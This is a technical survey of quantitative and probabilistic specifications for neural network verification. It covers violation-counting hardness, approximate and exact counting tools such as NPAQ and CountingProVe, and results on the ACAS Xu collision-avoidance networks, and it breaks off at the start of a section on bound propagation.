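# Quantitative and probabilistic specifications for neural networks

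## What a quantitative specification says that a yes-or-no property does not

Once training ends, a neural network's weights are fixed, so for verification it is a mathematical function that turns a list of input numbers (the pixels of an image, the readings of a sensor) into a list of output numbers, often one score per possible answer. Neural network verification is the field of proving statements about that function. Most work in the field aims to prove that the output is acceptable for every input in some set. A quantitative specification instead limits the share of inputs that may lead to an unacceptable output, or the probability of such an output when inputs are random.

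Properties that must hold for every input still dominate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 3,618 problem instances at the field's annual contest, and a tool scores on each by proving that the property holds or by finding an input that breaks it. Quantitative specifications developed alongside this work. Some researchers wanted to know how unsafe an unsafe network is, and others studied fairness, where the requirement concerns groups of people and no single input can break it.

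### Properties, counterexamples and the answers SAT and UNSAT

Write $f:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}^m$ for the network. A property consists of a precondition, which fixes a set $X$ of permitted inputs, and a postcondition $\psi$, which the network's output must meet on them. The property holds if

$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x)).$$

One permitted input with a bad output is enough to break it, hence the name worst-case property.

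Verifiers, the programs that check such properties, usually search for an $x$ in $X$ whose output fails $\psi$, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. Such an input is called a counterexample, or violation. If one exists, the verifier returns SAT, for "satisfiable", because the query "is there a violation?" has a solution. If the verifier proves that none exists, it returns UNSAT, and the property holds. SAT therefore means that the property fails, which confuses most newcomers. Notation can add to the confusion. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), for instance, writes the negation of the desired behaviour as its postcondition, so an input that "satisfies" the postcondition is unsafe.

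The most widely studied precondition is the perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a distance $r$ of a given input $x_0$:

$$\{x : \|x-x_0\|_p \le r\}.$$

The subscript $p$ indicates the norm used to measure distance. Under the maximum norm ($p=\infty$), every coordinate may move by up to $r$ independently of the others. A network is adversarially robust at $x_0$ if it gives the correct answer on the whole ball. (Many papers use ε for both the radius and a tolerated failure probability, so we use $r$ for the radius.) One contest benchmark uses small colour photographs with 3,072 values each and sets $r=1/255$, which lets every value move one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Even counting only whole steps, there are up to $3^{3072}$ images around each photograph, too many to test one at a time.

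The contest awards 10 points for a correct proof, 10 for a valid counterexample and none for a timeout, and it deducts 150 for a wrong answer. Additional counterexamples earn nothing, so the score does not measure how many exist.

### A triangle in the corner of a square

A very small network shows what a SAT answer conceals. It has two inputs and one output,

$$y = 1.9 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),$$

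where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$ is the standard nonlinear step in modern networks. The precondition is the unit square, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ both between 0 and 1. The postcondition is $y \ge 0$.

On the square, the sum $x_1+x_2$ is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and $y$ is negative exactly where $x_1+x_2>1.9$. At the corner (1, 1) the output is −0.1, so the worst-case property fails, and a verifier returns SAT with a violating point near that corner. The violating inputs fill a triangle with corners (0.9, 1), (1, 0.9) and (1, 1). Its two short sides have length 0.1, so its area is ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5% of the square.

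Replacing 1.9 with a constant $c$ between 1 and 2 changes the triangle's area to $(2-c)^2/2$. At $c=1$ half of the square violates the property, and at $c=1.999$ one part in two million does. The answer is SAT for both networks and changes to UNSAT only when $c$ reaches 2.

Marzari and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. Three of their small two-input test networks violate the same property on 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05% of the permitted inputs. A verifier returns SAT for all three, which doesn't help someone choose among them.

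### Fractions, probabilities, thresholds and ratios

The simplest number to ask for is the violation fraction. For a finite set of permitted inputs it is a ratio of counts,

$$\frac{|\{x\in X : \psi(f(x)) \text{ fails}\}|}{|X|},$$

and for a continuous set a ratio of volumes. The two agree closely on a fine grid. Round the unit square to two decimal places and it has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, of which 55 violate the example property, about 0.54%. With three decimals the count is 5,050 out of 1,002,001, about 0.504%. Computing such a count exactly is much harder than finding a single violation.

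A fraction treats all permitted inputs alike. The violation probability weights them by an input distribution with density $p(x)$. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define it as an integral:

$$P_{x\sim p}[\psi(f(x)) \text{ fails}] = \int_X \mathbb{1}[\psi(f(x)) \text{ fails}]\; p(x)\,dx.$$

The indicator function $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 where the condition in brackets is true and 0 elsewhere, so the integral is the total probability of the violating inputs. If $p$ is uniform, this is the violation fraction, 0.5% in the example. Changing $p$ changes the result even though the network and the triangle stay the same. If the two inputs are independent and each has density $2x$, which makes values near 1 more likely, the probability rises to about 1.9%. If each instead has density $2(1-x)$, which makes values near 0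 more likely, it drops to about 0.0017%.

Webb and colleagues treat a violation probability of exactly zero as equivalent to the classical verified property. This holds if the network is continuous, the permitted set is a box, the density is positive throughout and a violation means a strict inequality such as $y<0$, because any violating input then has a small region of violating neighbours with positive probability. The equivalence can fail if a violation means a non-strict inequality. For instance, if we set $c=2$ in the example and require $y>0$ instead of $y\ge 0$, the only violation is the corner (1, 1). A single point has no area, so the violation probability is zero even though a verifier correctly returns SAT.

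Engineers usually need a pass mark as well as a measurement, and the threshold form supplies one:

$$P_{x\sim p}[\psi(f(x)) \text{ fails}] \le \varepsilon.$$

The example network passes at ε = 1% and fails at ε = 0.1%. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) expresses the same idea with a triple $(I, O, p)$, which a network satisfies if it maps at least a proportion $p$ of the input set $I$, measured by volume, into the output set $O$. The two thresholds above correspond to $p = 0.99$ and $p = 0.999$. If the worst-case property holds, the triple holds with $p = 1$. A threshold specification still gives a yes-or-no verdict, but a single violating input no longer makes the network fail.

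Some requirements compare two probabilities. The standard example is demographic parity, a fairness criterion for a network that makes yes-or-no decisions about people, such as hiring or credit. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, write it as

$$\frac{P[f(x)=\text{yes} \mid x \text{ is disadvantaged}]}{P[f(x)=\text{yes} \mid x \text{ is advantaged}]} \ge \gamma,$$

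with γ = 0.8 as a common choice. If a network approves 50% of advantaged applicants and 35% of disadvantaged ones, the ratio is 0.7 and the network fails. No applicant is a counterexample, though. Every refusal might look defensible by itself, and the violation exists only in the two rates, so a search for one bad input has nothing to find.

Dependency fairness, a worst-case property, requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender get the same decision. Boetius and colleagues point out that a developer can satisfy it trivially by withholding the attribute from the network, which they consider insufficient for fairness. Their general form of specification covers everything in this list. It requires a function of any number of probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_v$ to be non-negative, where each is the probability that some condition on the input and output holds. Demographic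 parity uses four: the probability that a person is disadvantaged, the probability that a person is advantaged, and the probability of each together with a "yes" decision.

### One input or the whole data distribution

"The probability that the network fails" can mean two quite different things, depending on what is random.

In the local version somebody picks one input $x$, and only its perturbation is random. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines local probabilistic robustness as

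$$PR(x,r) = P_{x'\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}[f(x')=f(x)],$$

where $f$ stands for the predicted label and $p(\cdot\mid x)$ is a distribution over the perturbation ball of radius $r$ around $x$. The formula compares the new label with the old one, whether or not the old one was right. A network that calls a stop sign a speed limit, and goes on doing so under every perturbation, scores a perfect 1 on that image.

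In the global version the input is random too. The most direct form averages the local value over the data distribution $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[PR(x,r)].$$

An average hides how failures are distributed across inputs. A global value of 99.9% could describe a network that fails on one perturbation in a thousand around every input, or one that is flawless around 999 inputs in a thousand but changes its answer under every random perturbation of the remaining one. Zhao notes that the inner expectation can be replaced with a risk measure such as conditional value-at-risk, which averages over the worst tail.

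Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, take another global route and draw pairs of inputs:

$$P_{x,x'\sim D}\big(\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le k\|x'-x\| \;\big|\; \|x'-x\|\le\delta\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The specification requires that, among pairs of realistic inputs within δ of each other, all but a share ε have outputs at most $k$ times as far apart as the inputs. Here $f$ returns real-valued scores, since a distance between labels makes little sense. The worst-case counterpart would require any two inputs within δ of each other, anywhere in the input space, to get the same label. Mangal and colleagues call that too strong for practical use. On a connected input space, only a constant classifier could satisfy it, because any classifier that uses at least two labels has a boundary between them, and close pairs on opposite sides of that boundary get different labels.

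A local figure is useful for a question about one known situation, such as sensor noise on a given image. It does not measure how often the network fails in use, because someone chose the image.

### ACAS Xu and the property φ2

The history of ACAS Xu, the field's standard test case, illustrates these distinctions. The system helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions by recommending horizontal turns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks, reports that the system's developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware. They then explored using 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 MB, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes as input the distance to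 the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

The formal safety property φ2 concerns a distant, slow intruder. It applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and the network's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. It requires that "clear of conflict" not get the highest score, which would rank it as the worst option. Katz and colleagues checked 36 of the networks and got SAT, meaning a violation exists, on 35. (Marzari and colleagues give 34.) They report that the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and that this later turned out to be acceptable behaviour.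 The SAT verdicts don't distinguish networks that violate the property often from those that violate it rarely.

Marzari and colleagues revisited φ2 to estimate what fraction of inputs violate it. For the network that covers a previous "weak left" and 60 seconds to loss of vertical separation, their randomized algorithm put the fraction between 2.35% and 5.22%. They translate the lower figure into at least 23,547 violating inputs at three decimal places, whereas a verifier returns one counterexample. That count looks too small, because it is 2.35% of 1,002,001, the size of a three-decimal grid over two inputs, and these networks have five. The percentage is therefore safer to quote. The intervals for the five ACAS Xu networks in their main results all overlap, so they do not establish which of the five violates φ2 least.

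### The specification and the method that checks it

Those intervals come from an algorithm that makes random choices, but random methods and proofs can each be used with either probabilistic or worst-case specifications. The specification defines what must be true of the network, and the method determines how far anyone can trust the verdict. A certain guarantee always holds, given the specification and its input distribution, whereas a statistical guarantee relies on random draws and has at most a stated small probability of being wrong.

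| | Certain guarantee | Statistical guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| **Worst-case property** | Reluplex and most contest verifiers | Randomized smoothing; verification by conformal prediction |
| **Quantitative property** | Bounds by splitting the input space | Randomized counting of violations |

The left column holds proofs. For quantitative properties, Boetius and colleagues compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a probability. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also computes a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe. The randomized counting algorithm at bottom right produced the φ2 intervals.

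The top right cell causes the most confusion because randomized smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee but sounds like a probabilistic specification. It replaces the classifier with a new one, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the label with the most votes. One can calculate from the vote shares a radius within which no perturbation changes the new classifier's label. Randomness enters the guarantee because the vote shares come from a finite number of draws, which leaves a small chance that the calculated radius is too large. Zhao therefore groups smoothing with the methods that look for a largest safe radius, separately from probabilistic robustness.

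NNV, a contest tool from Vanderbilt University, includes a mode based on conformal prediction, which derives output ranges from random samples. According to its developers' description, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, this mode copes better with large networks but can provide only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, another contest tool, provides neither a sound guarantee nor a probabilistic one. Its developer calls its UNSAT answers "high-confidence but unsound" and states no probability of error.

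Checking a quantitative specification with a statistical method involves two probabilities, which readers often confuse. Suppose an engineer draws 919 independent random inputs, finds no violation, and reports with 99% confidence that the violation probability is at most 0.5%. The 0.5% is ε, and it means that at most one input in 200 leads to a bad output from the network. The 99% describes the procedure. If the true violation probability were above 0.5%, all 919 draws would be clean less than 1% of the time. More clean draws would raise the confidence for the same ε without changing how often the network fails.

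For φ2, likewise, the range from 2.35% to 5.22% describes how often the network violates the property. With the settings used for the algorithm of Marzari and colleagues, each end of the range has a chance of less than $2^{-7}$, about 0.8%, of being wrong. This chance accounts only for error from the algorithm's random choices. It does not account for error in the assumption that all encounters within the precondition are equally likely, which is not based on air traffic data.

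## Counting the inputs that violate a property

The φ2 intervals are estimates because an exact count takes too long even for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu. Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty in the 1970s when they studied how to count the solutions of logical formulas. To prove that the difficulty extends to neural networks, researchers rewrite a formula as a network.

### Model counting and #P

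A Boolean formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". Most tools expect conjunctive normal form (CNF), in which the formula is an "and" of clauses, each clause is an "or" of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. A model of the formula is an assignment of truth values that makes it true (the word has nothing to do with machine-learning models), and model counting asks how many models there are. Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020), in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, give a small example:

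$$(p \lor \neg q)\land(q\lor\neg p).$$

The two clauses force $p$ and $q$ to be equal, so two of the four possible assignments are models. A program that only decides satisfiability would return "yes" without counting them.

Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. For satisfiability, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many valid certificates exist. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it also belongs to #P. "Fast" means the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that model counting is #P-complete.

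Counting a formula's models (its satisfying assignments) is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when its count isn't zero. Sometimes counting is much harder. Satisfiability is easy to check for a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of "ands", because one "and" that doesn't contain both a variable and its negation is enough. But Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt (2026) note in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* that exact counting is still intractable for DNF formulas.

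### Turning a formula into a network

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proved that counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-hard for binarized networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are all +1 or −1. The proof turns any CNF formula into such a network.

Let +1 stand for true and −1 for false. Each clause becomes one neuron, which connects only to the variables in that clause, with weight +1 for a plain variable and −1 for a negated one. If the clause has $m$ literals, the neuron adds them up, adds a constant $m-1$, and outputs +1 if the result is at least zero and −1 otherwise. When every literal is false the sum is $-m$, the result is −1, and so is the output. A single true literal raises the sum by 2, which is enough to turn the output to +1. A final neuron adds the outputs of all $n$ clause neurons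 and subtracts $n$, so it outputs +1 only if every clause is true. (The published proof uses the constant $m$, which would let a clause with no true literal through, and it gives each clause its own copies of the variables, which would inflate the count. With $m-1$ and shared inputs the theorem holds.)

For the formula above, the clause neurons compute the signs of $p-q+1$ and $q-p+1$. Both signs are +1 when $p$ and $q$ agree, and one is −1 when they differ.

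If the property is that the network never outputs +1, the inputs that violate it correspond one-to-one with the formula's satisfying assignments. The network has one neuron per clause plus one more, so it is quick to build, and a fast algorithm for counting violations exactly would also give a fast way to count the satisfying assignments of any CNF formula.

Marzari and colleagues used the same idea for networks with ReLU neurons, where a clause becomes $1-\max(0,\,1-\sum_j q_j)$ and each literal $q_j$ is 0 or 1. They concluded that counting violations is #P-complete for general networks. The problem is in #P because, on a finite set of inputs, running the network once checks whether an input is a violation. The inputs must be restricted to 0 and 1 because, if they could take values in between, the clause "$p$ or $q$" would also accept $p=q=0.5$, and the two counts would no longer match.

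#P-hardness does not mean that counting must take exponential time, although people often read it that way. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) counts the models of formulas with three literals per clause in less than exponential time, which refuted a widely used conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Polynomial time remains another matter, since a polynomial-time counter would imply P = NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the chance that P ≠ NP at 96%. The new algorithms don't help anyone count in practice either. OpenAI published a similar one, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers every formula that fits in a computer.

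### Relative error and absolute error

Few people need the exact count, so an approximation is usually enough. Whether it is easier to compute depends on how one measures the error.

A multiplicative guarantee bounds the relative error. If the true count is $C$, the algorithm must return a number $r$ with

$$P\left[\frac{C}{1+\varepsilon}\le r\le(1+\varepsilon)\,C\right]\ge 1-\delta.$$

Here ε is a tolerance on the count (in the threshold specifications above it was a limit on the violation probability), and δ is the chance that the algorithm's random choices produce an estimate outside that tolerance. Because the tolerance is a factor multiplying the count, an acceptable estimate must be 0 when $C=0$ and positive when $C \geq 1$, however loose the tolerance is. An algorithm with this guarantee can therefore tell whether a formula has any models, which is the satisfiability problem again.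 Baluta and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time randomized algorithm can provide this guarantee for networks unless NP = RP, meaning that randomized algorithms could solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

DNF formulas show that the obstacle to approximating a count is determining whether it is zero, rather than counting itself. Counting a DNF formula's satisfying assignments exactly is intractable, but checking whether any exist is easy, and Burkhardt and colleagues build on efficient algorithms that approximate the count within any chosen factor.

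An additive guarantee bounds the absolute error in the violation fraction, and random sampling delivers it cheaply. Draw $N$ inputs uniformly and record the share that violate the property. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average, that share is within η of the true fraction with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\eta^2}.$$

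For an error of one percentage point and 99% confidence this comes to 26,492 draws, whether the network has two inputs or two million.

An estimate accurate to within one percentage point can miss many violations. A network with 100 binary inputs has about $1.3\times10^{30}$ possible inputs, so a network with no violations and a network with $10^{28}$ of them can produce the same estimate. Plain sampling needs on the order of a billion draws to detect a violation fraction of one in a billion.

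### NPAQ: hashing the solutions into buckets

NPAQ, a tool by Baluta and colleagues, still provides the multiplicative guarantee for binarized networks. It passes the hard part to a SAT solver, a program that searches for satisfying assignments. Such solvers are often fast in practice, but nobody can promise that they will be.

NPAQ first rewrites the network as a formula. One neuron in the paper's running example adds three inputs of ±1, subtracts 2, rescales the result with constants learned in training, and outputs +1 if

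$$0.8\,(x_1+x_2+x_3-2+0.37)+2\ge 0.$$

This simplifies to $x_1+x_2+x_3\ge-0.87$. Three values of ±1 can only add up to −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least two of its inputs are +1. Every neuron in an internal layer reduces to a condition of the form "at least $k$ of these literals are true".

Next, NPAQ translates the conditions into clauses. A compact translation needs helper variables, which can introduce extra models. For the condition that $x_1$ and $x_3$ both be true, the translation contains a helper variable whose value makes no difference, so the formula has two models although the condition has only one solution. The extra model doesn't change a SAT solver's answer, but it does change the count. NPAQ therefore counts only the distinct assignments to the original variables. Baluta and colleagues prove that this gives the correct number, because every solution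 extends to at least one model and every model gives a solution when its helper variables are removed.

The counter uses random hashing. A random parity constraint selects a random subset of the input bits and requires that an even (or odd) number of them be 1, which on average keeps half of the solutions. Together, $k$ such constraints divide the inputs into $2^k$ buckets. The counter adds constraints until one bucket holds few enough solutions for the SAT solver to list, then multiplies the number of solutions in that bucket by the number of buckets. If 20 constraints leave 50 solutions in the bucket, the estimate is $50 \times 2^{20}$, or about 52 million. Parity constraints scatter neighbouring inputs across buckets, so one bucket is fairly representative even if the solutions cluster together. Repeating the procedure with new random constraints raises confidence in the estimate.

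This is consistent with the hardness result because a single call to the SAT solver can take exponential time, even though the number of calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

The tests covered 84 networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters, trained on shrunken black-and-white images of digits or on census records. The networks produced 1,056 formulas, and NPAQ solved 1,025 (97.1%) within 24 hours each. The default settings were ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so each answer is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%. In a trial on three formulas, lowering ε to 0.1 made NPAQ take about 16 times as long and changed the counts by roughly 10% at most, which suggests the estimates are usually more accurate than the guarantee requires.

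The 97.1% looks less impressive given that most of the formulas cover few enough inputs to check them all. Of the 1,056 formulas, 960 concern images that differ from a given one in at most five of 100 pixels. There are about 75 million ways to flip exactly five pixels, and a graphics card can run networks this small on that many images in minutes. Even so, 26 of NPAQ's 31 timeouts were on these formulas. The better evidence for NPAQ is that it solved 91 of the other 96 formulas, which range over as many as $2^{96}$ inputs, too many to try one by one.

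The best-known finding concerns adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading inputs to the training data to make a network more robust. Baluta and colleagues compared 16 adversarially trained networks with counterparts trained without it, allowing up to two flipped pixels. In 11 of the 16 comparisons, the adversarially trained network had more adversarial inputs. The largest increase was from an average of 518 per image to 961, a ratio of 1.86. But if each count may be off by a factor of 1.8, the ratio of two counts may be off by a factor of 3.24, so the guarantee doesn't establish any of the 11 differences. Exact counts would have shown whether the differences were real, and they would have been easy to compute, since there are only 5,051 ways to flip at most two of 100 pixels.

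A result on the larger input spaces is more reliable. The researchers trained networks with a hidden trigger, a pixel pattern meant to force a chosen answer. In one network, the trigger worked on 77.7% of test images but on only 0.19% of all possible images that contain it. Most possible images look like static, so the 0.19% figure depends heavily on treating every image as equally likely.

Encoding the problem into CNF and running a counter has since become a standard baseline elsewhere. For example, *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares its own counter for groups of decision trees with this approach.

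### Exact counts from decision diagrams

For binarized networks, exact counting can beat approximate counting. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) converts the network into binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test one input bit at each node and end in "true" or "false". For the neuron that needs two of three inputs, the diagram has four nodes, because each step depends only on how many of the inputs so far were true. An "at least $k$ of $n$" condition takes about $k(n-k)$ nodes. The tool then combines the diagrams of successive layers and restricts them to the inputs of interest.

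Counting on a finished diagram is easy. A program works back from the ends, adding up at each node the number of assignments that lead to "true" through either branch. The difficulty is that the combined diagram can become extremely large.

The tool handled networks with up to four internal blocks, 200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs, and ran between 5 and 1,340 times faster than the approximate SAT-based approach. #P-hardness is a worst-case result, and trained networks do not necessarily produce the hardest formulas.

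Both tools work only on binarized networks, though. Marzari and colleagues point out that converting an ordinary network into a binarized one does not generally preserve its violations, so a count for the converted network gives little information about the original.

### Splitting the input space until each piece is uniform

For ordinary networks, Marzari and colleagues count violating inputs exactly using any standard verifier, which they call up to twice on each region of the input space. The first call checks whether the region contains a violating input. If it doesn't, the region adds nothing to the count. Otherwise, the second call checks whether the region contains a safe input. If it doesn't, the whole region is added to the count. If the region contains both kinds, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the process on each half.

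In one example, a toy network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and should never produce a negative output. With inputs limited to two decimal places, the algorithm finds that 8,951 of the 10,201 possible points (87.7%) violate this property. The count is exact only if the verifier always determines correctly whether a violation exists. An incomplete verifier sometimes fails to rule out a violation that isn't there, which can make the count too high.

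Exact counting is slow because any region that straddles the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs must be split again. With 1,001 grid values per input, the boundary passes through something like a thousand cells in two dimensions and can pass through $10^{12}$ in five. Each verifier call must also solve an NP-complete problem. The measured times are consistent with this explanation. For networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, exact counting took between 196 and 234 minutes with two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours for any network with five or ten. Newer branch-and-bound tools are much faster, but they compute only guaranteed bounds on the fraction of inputs that violate the property.

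### CountingProVe: following one random path

CountingProVe, the algorithm that produced the φ2 intervals, follows a single random path through the splits instead of exploring every region, then scales up what it finds at the end of the path. One trial goes as follows.

1. Draw random inputs from the current region and keep those that violate the property.
2. Choose one input coordinate and cut the region at the median of these violations, so that about half of them lie on each side.
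3. Toss a fair coin, keep one side and discard the other.
4. After $s$ such cuts, count the violations in the small remaining region exactly. Call this number $W$.
5. Return the estimate $Z=2^{s-\beta}\,W$, where β is a small positive safety margin.

The algorithm runs $t$ independent trials and reports the smallest estimate as a lower bound on the true number of violations, $V$. Dividing this bound by the number of permitted inputs gives a lower bound on the fraction of them that violate the property.

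The proof that the bound is valid is short. Take any one violating input. At each cut it lies on one side or the other, and the coin keeps that side with probability ½, wherever the cut falls. It therefore survives all $s$ cuts with probability $2^{-s}$. Adding this up over all violations gives

$$\mathbb{E}[W]=2^{-s}V,\qquad \mathbb{E}[Z]=2^{s-\beta}\cdot2^{-s}V=2^{-\beta}V.$$

Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative exceeds a value $a$ with probability at most its average divided by $a$. With $a=V$,

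$$P[Z>V]\le\frac{2^{-\beta}V}{V}=2^{-\beta}.$$

The smallest of $t$ estimates is too high only if all of them are, which has probability at most $2^{-\beta t}$.

Bad cuts make the lower bound looser, but it remains valid. They divide the violations unevenly, so some trials end in a region with very few violations and lower the minimum. To get an upper bound, the algorithm runs again on the opposite property, which gives a lower bound on the safe fraction, and subtracts that from 1.

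Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and $t$ = 350. With this β, a single trial may overestimate with probability up to 98.6%, but 350 trials reduce that limit to the $2^{-7}$ mentioned earlier. They state 99% confidence for the interval, which is correct for each end separately. The chance that at least one end fails is at most twice $2^{-7}$, so the interval as a whole holds with probability at least 98.4%.

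A larger β needs fewer trials but gives a wider interval. On a network whose true violation fraction is 55.22%, the algorithm with the settings above returned 54.13% to 57.5% in 34 minutes. With β = 1.5 and five trials, it returned 19.39% to 84.35% in 32 seconds. Nearly all of that width comes from β, because multiplying 55.22% by $2^{-1.5}$ already gives 19.5%.

The proof also assumes that the final count $W$ is exact. The algorithm computes $W$ with ProVe, a tool that passes intervals of input values through the network and splits them whenever the output interval doesn't settle whether the property holds. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes ProVe as over-approximating the unsafe region, which could make a lower bound too high. The effect seems negligible here, because replacing ProVe with other verifiers gave identical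 intervals in tests with the same random seed.

### Why "polynomial time" does not contradict #P-hardness

Marzari and colleagues show that CountingProVe runs in polynomial time if the number of samples and the time allowed for each exact count grow at most polynomially, and if each cut shrinks the problem by at least a fixed proportion. The last condition ensures that a modest number of cuts leaves a region of constant size. This result appears to conflict with the fact that the counting problem has no fast solution.

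The hardness result rules out a fast algorithm that always estimates the true count to within a fixed factor, but CountingProVe guarantees only a valid lower bound, which may be far from that count. If a network is built from a formula with exactly one satisfying assignment among $2^{100}$, the random path almost certainly discards that assignment at some point. The final region then contains no violation, and the algorithm reports a lower bound of 0. This bound is correct but doesn't show whether the formula is satisfiable.

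### What CountingProVe found on ACAS Xu

Exact counting ran out of time on all 34 ACAS Xu networks that Marzari and colleagues tested on φ2. CountingProVe finished on all of them, taking about four hours for each. The table shows some of their results, with the ACAS Xu networks numbered by previous advisory and by time to loss of vertical separation.

| Network | Inputs | Exact count | CountingProVe interval | CountingProVe time |
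|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 20.78% in 234 min | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min |
| Small test network | 5 | none after 24 hours | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 min |
| Small test network | 10 | none after 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu 2_1, φ2 | 5 | none after 24 hours | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 min |
| ACAS Xu 2_7, φ2 | 5 | none after 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |
| ACAS Xu 3_3, φ2 | 5 | none after 24 hours | 0% to 2.54% | 245 min |

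The intervals are 2.83 percentage points wide on average, which is narrow for a network that fails on half of its inputs but wide for one that fails on 3%. The intervals for all 34 networks overlap, not just those for the five noted earlier, because the highest lower bound (2.35%) is below the lowest upper bound (2.50%).

A standard verifier proved in 74 seconds that network 3_3 satisfies φ2, so its true violation fraction is zero, even though the paper lists it among the networks that violate the property. CountingProVe established only that the fraction is at most 2.54%. This gap is partly due to the safety margin. Even with perfectly balanced cuts, β = 0.02 reduces a safe fraction of 100% to 98.6%, so an upper bound much below 1.4% is practically unattainable. For φ3, which the networks satisfy, the five reported upper bounds lie between 2.26% and 2.88%.

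Plain sampling does better on these networks. By the formula above, 26,492 random inputs give an interval two percentage points wide with 99% confidence, and a network with 300 hidden neurons processes them in well under a second. CountingProVe used a sample size of 3 million on ACAS Xu just to choose where to cut. With that many uniform draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of about ±0.1 percentage points. Both guarantees are statistical, so CountingProVe's four hours don't provide a stronger kind of assurance. Its advantage is that its margin β is proportional to the count, so with well-placed cuts its lower bound could stay close to a very small violation fraction. But it finds the cuts by random sampling, which turns up few violations when they are rare. ε-ProVe, a later tool by some of the same researchers, relies on random samples from the start.

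### What a grid does to the meaning of a count

ACAS Xu's inputs are continuous, so a network that violates a property on any region with positive volume has infinitely many violating inputs. A finite count requires a grid. Marzari and colleagues round inputs to three decimal places. Each further decimal place multiplies the number of grid points by about ten per input, or about 100,000 for a network with five inputs, so a raw count mostly reflects the choice of grid. For continuous inputs, Corsi and colleagues recommend interpreting the count as the portion of the input space that violates the property.

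That reading works if the grid is fine compared with the violating region. With the constant set to 1.999, the violating triangle in the corner of the unit square covers 0.00005% of the square. On a grid with two decimal places, one point out of 10,201 falls inside it, the corner (1, 1), so the grid estimate is 0.0098%, almost 200 times too high. A grid can also underestimate. If a network fails whenever its first input lies between 0.503 and 0.507, it fails on 0.4% of the square but on no point of that grid. A count of zero on a grid therefore doesn't prove the property for real-valued inputs.

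Resolution also affects the algorithm. On φ2, Marzari and colleagues got intervals about 65 percentage points wide with one decimal place, 2.8 with three and 2.2 with five, while the running time rose from about 213 to 315 minutes. Binarized networks avoid this problem because their inputs are already discrete.

Measuring the volume of the violating region directly would avoid the grid, but it would still be hard. A ReLU network is linear on each of many polytopes (regions with flat sides), so when the postcondition is a linear inequality, the violating region is also a collection of polytopes. Zhang, Ge and Ma report that computing the exact volume of even one polytope from its linear constraints is #P-hard.

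## Bounding the violation probability by splitting the input space

Exact counting has to resolve every box on the boundary between safe and violating inputs. An algorithm that stops earlier can still compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the violation probability if it tracks the total probability of the unresolved boxes. It needs a fast way to prove that a box contains only safe inputs or only violating ones, and verifiers for worst-case properties already provide this.

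### Bound propagation

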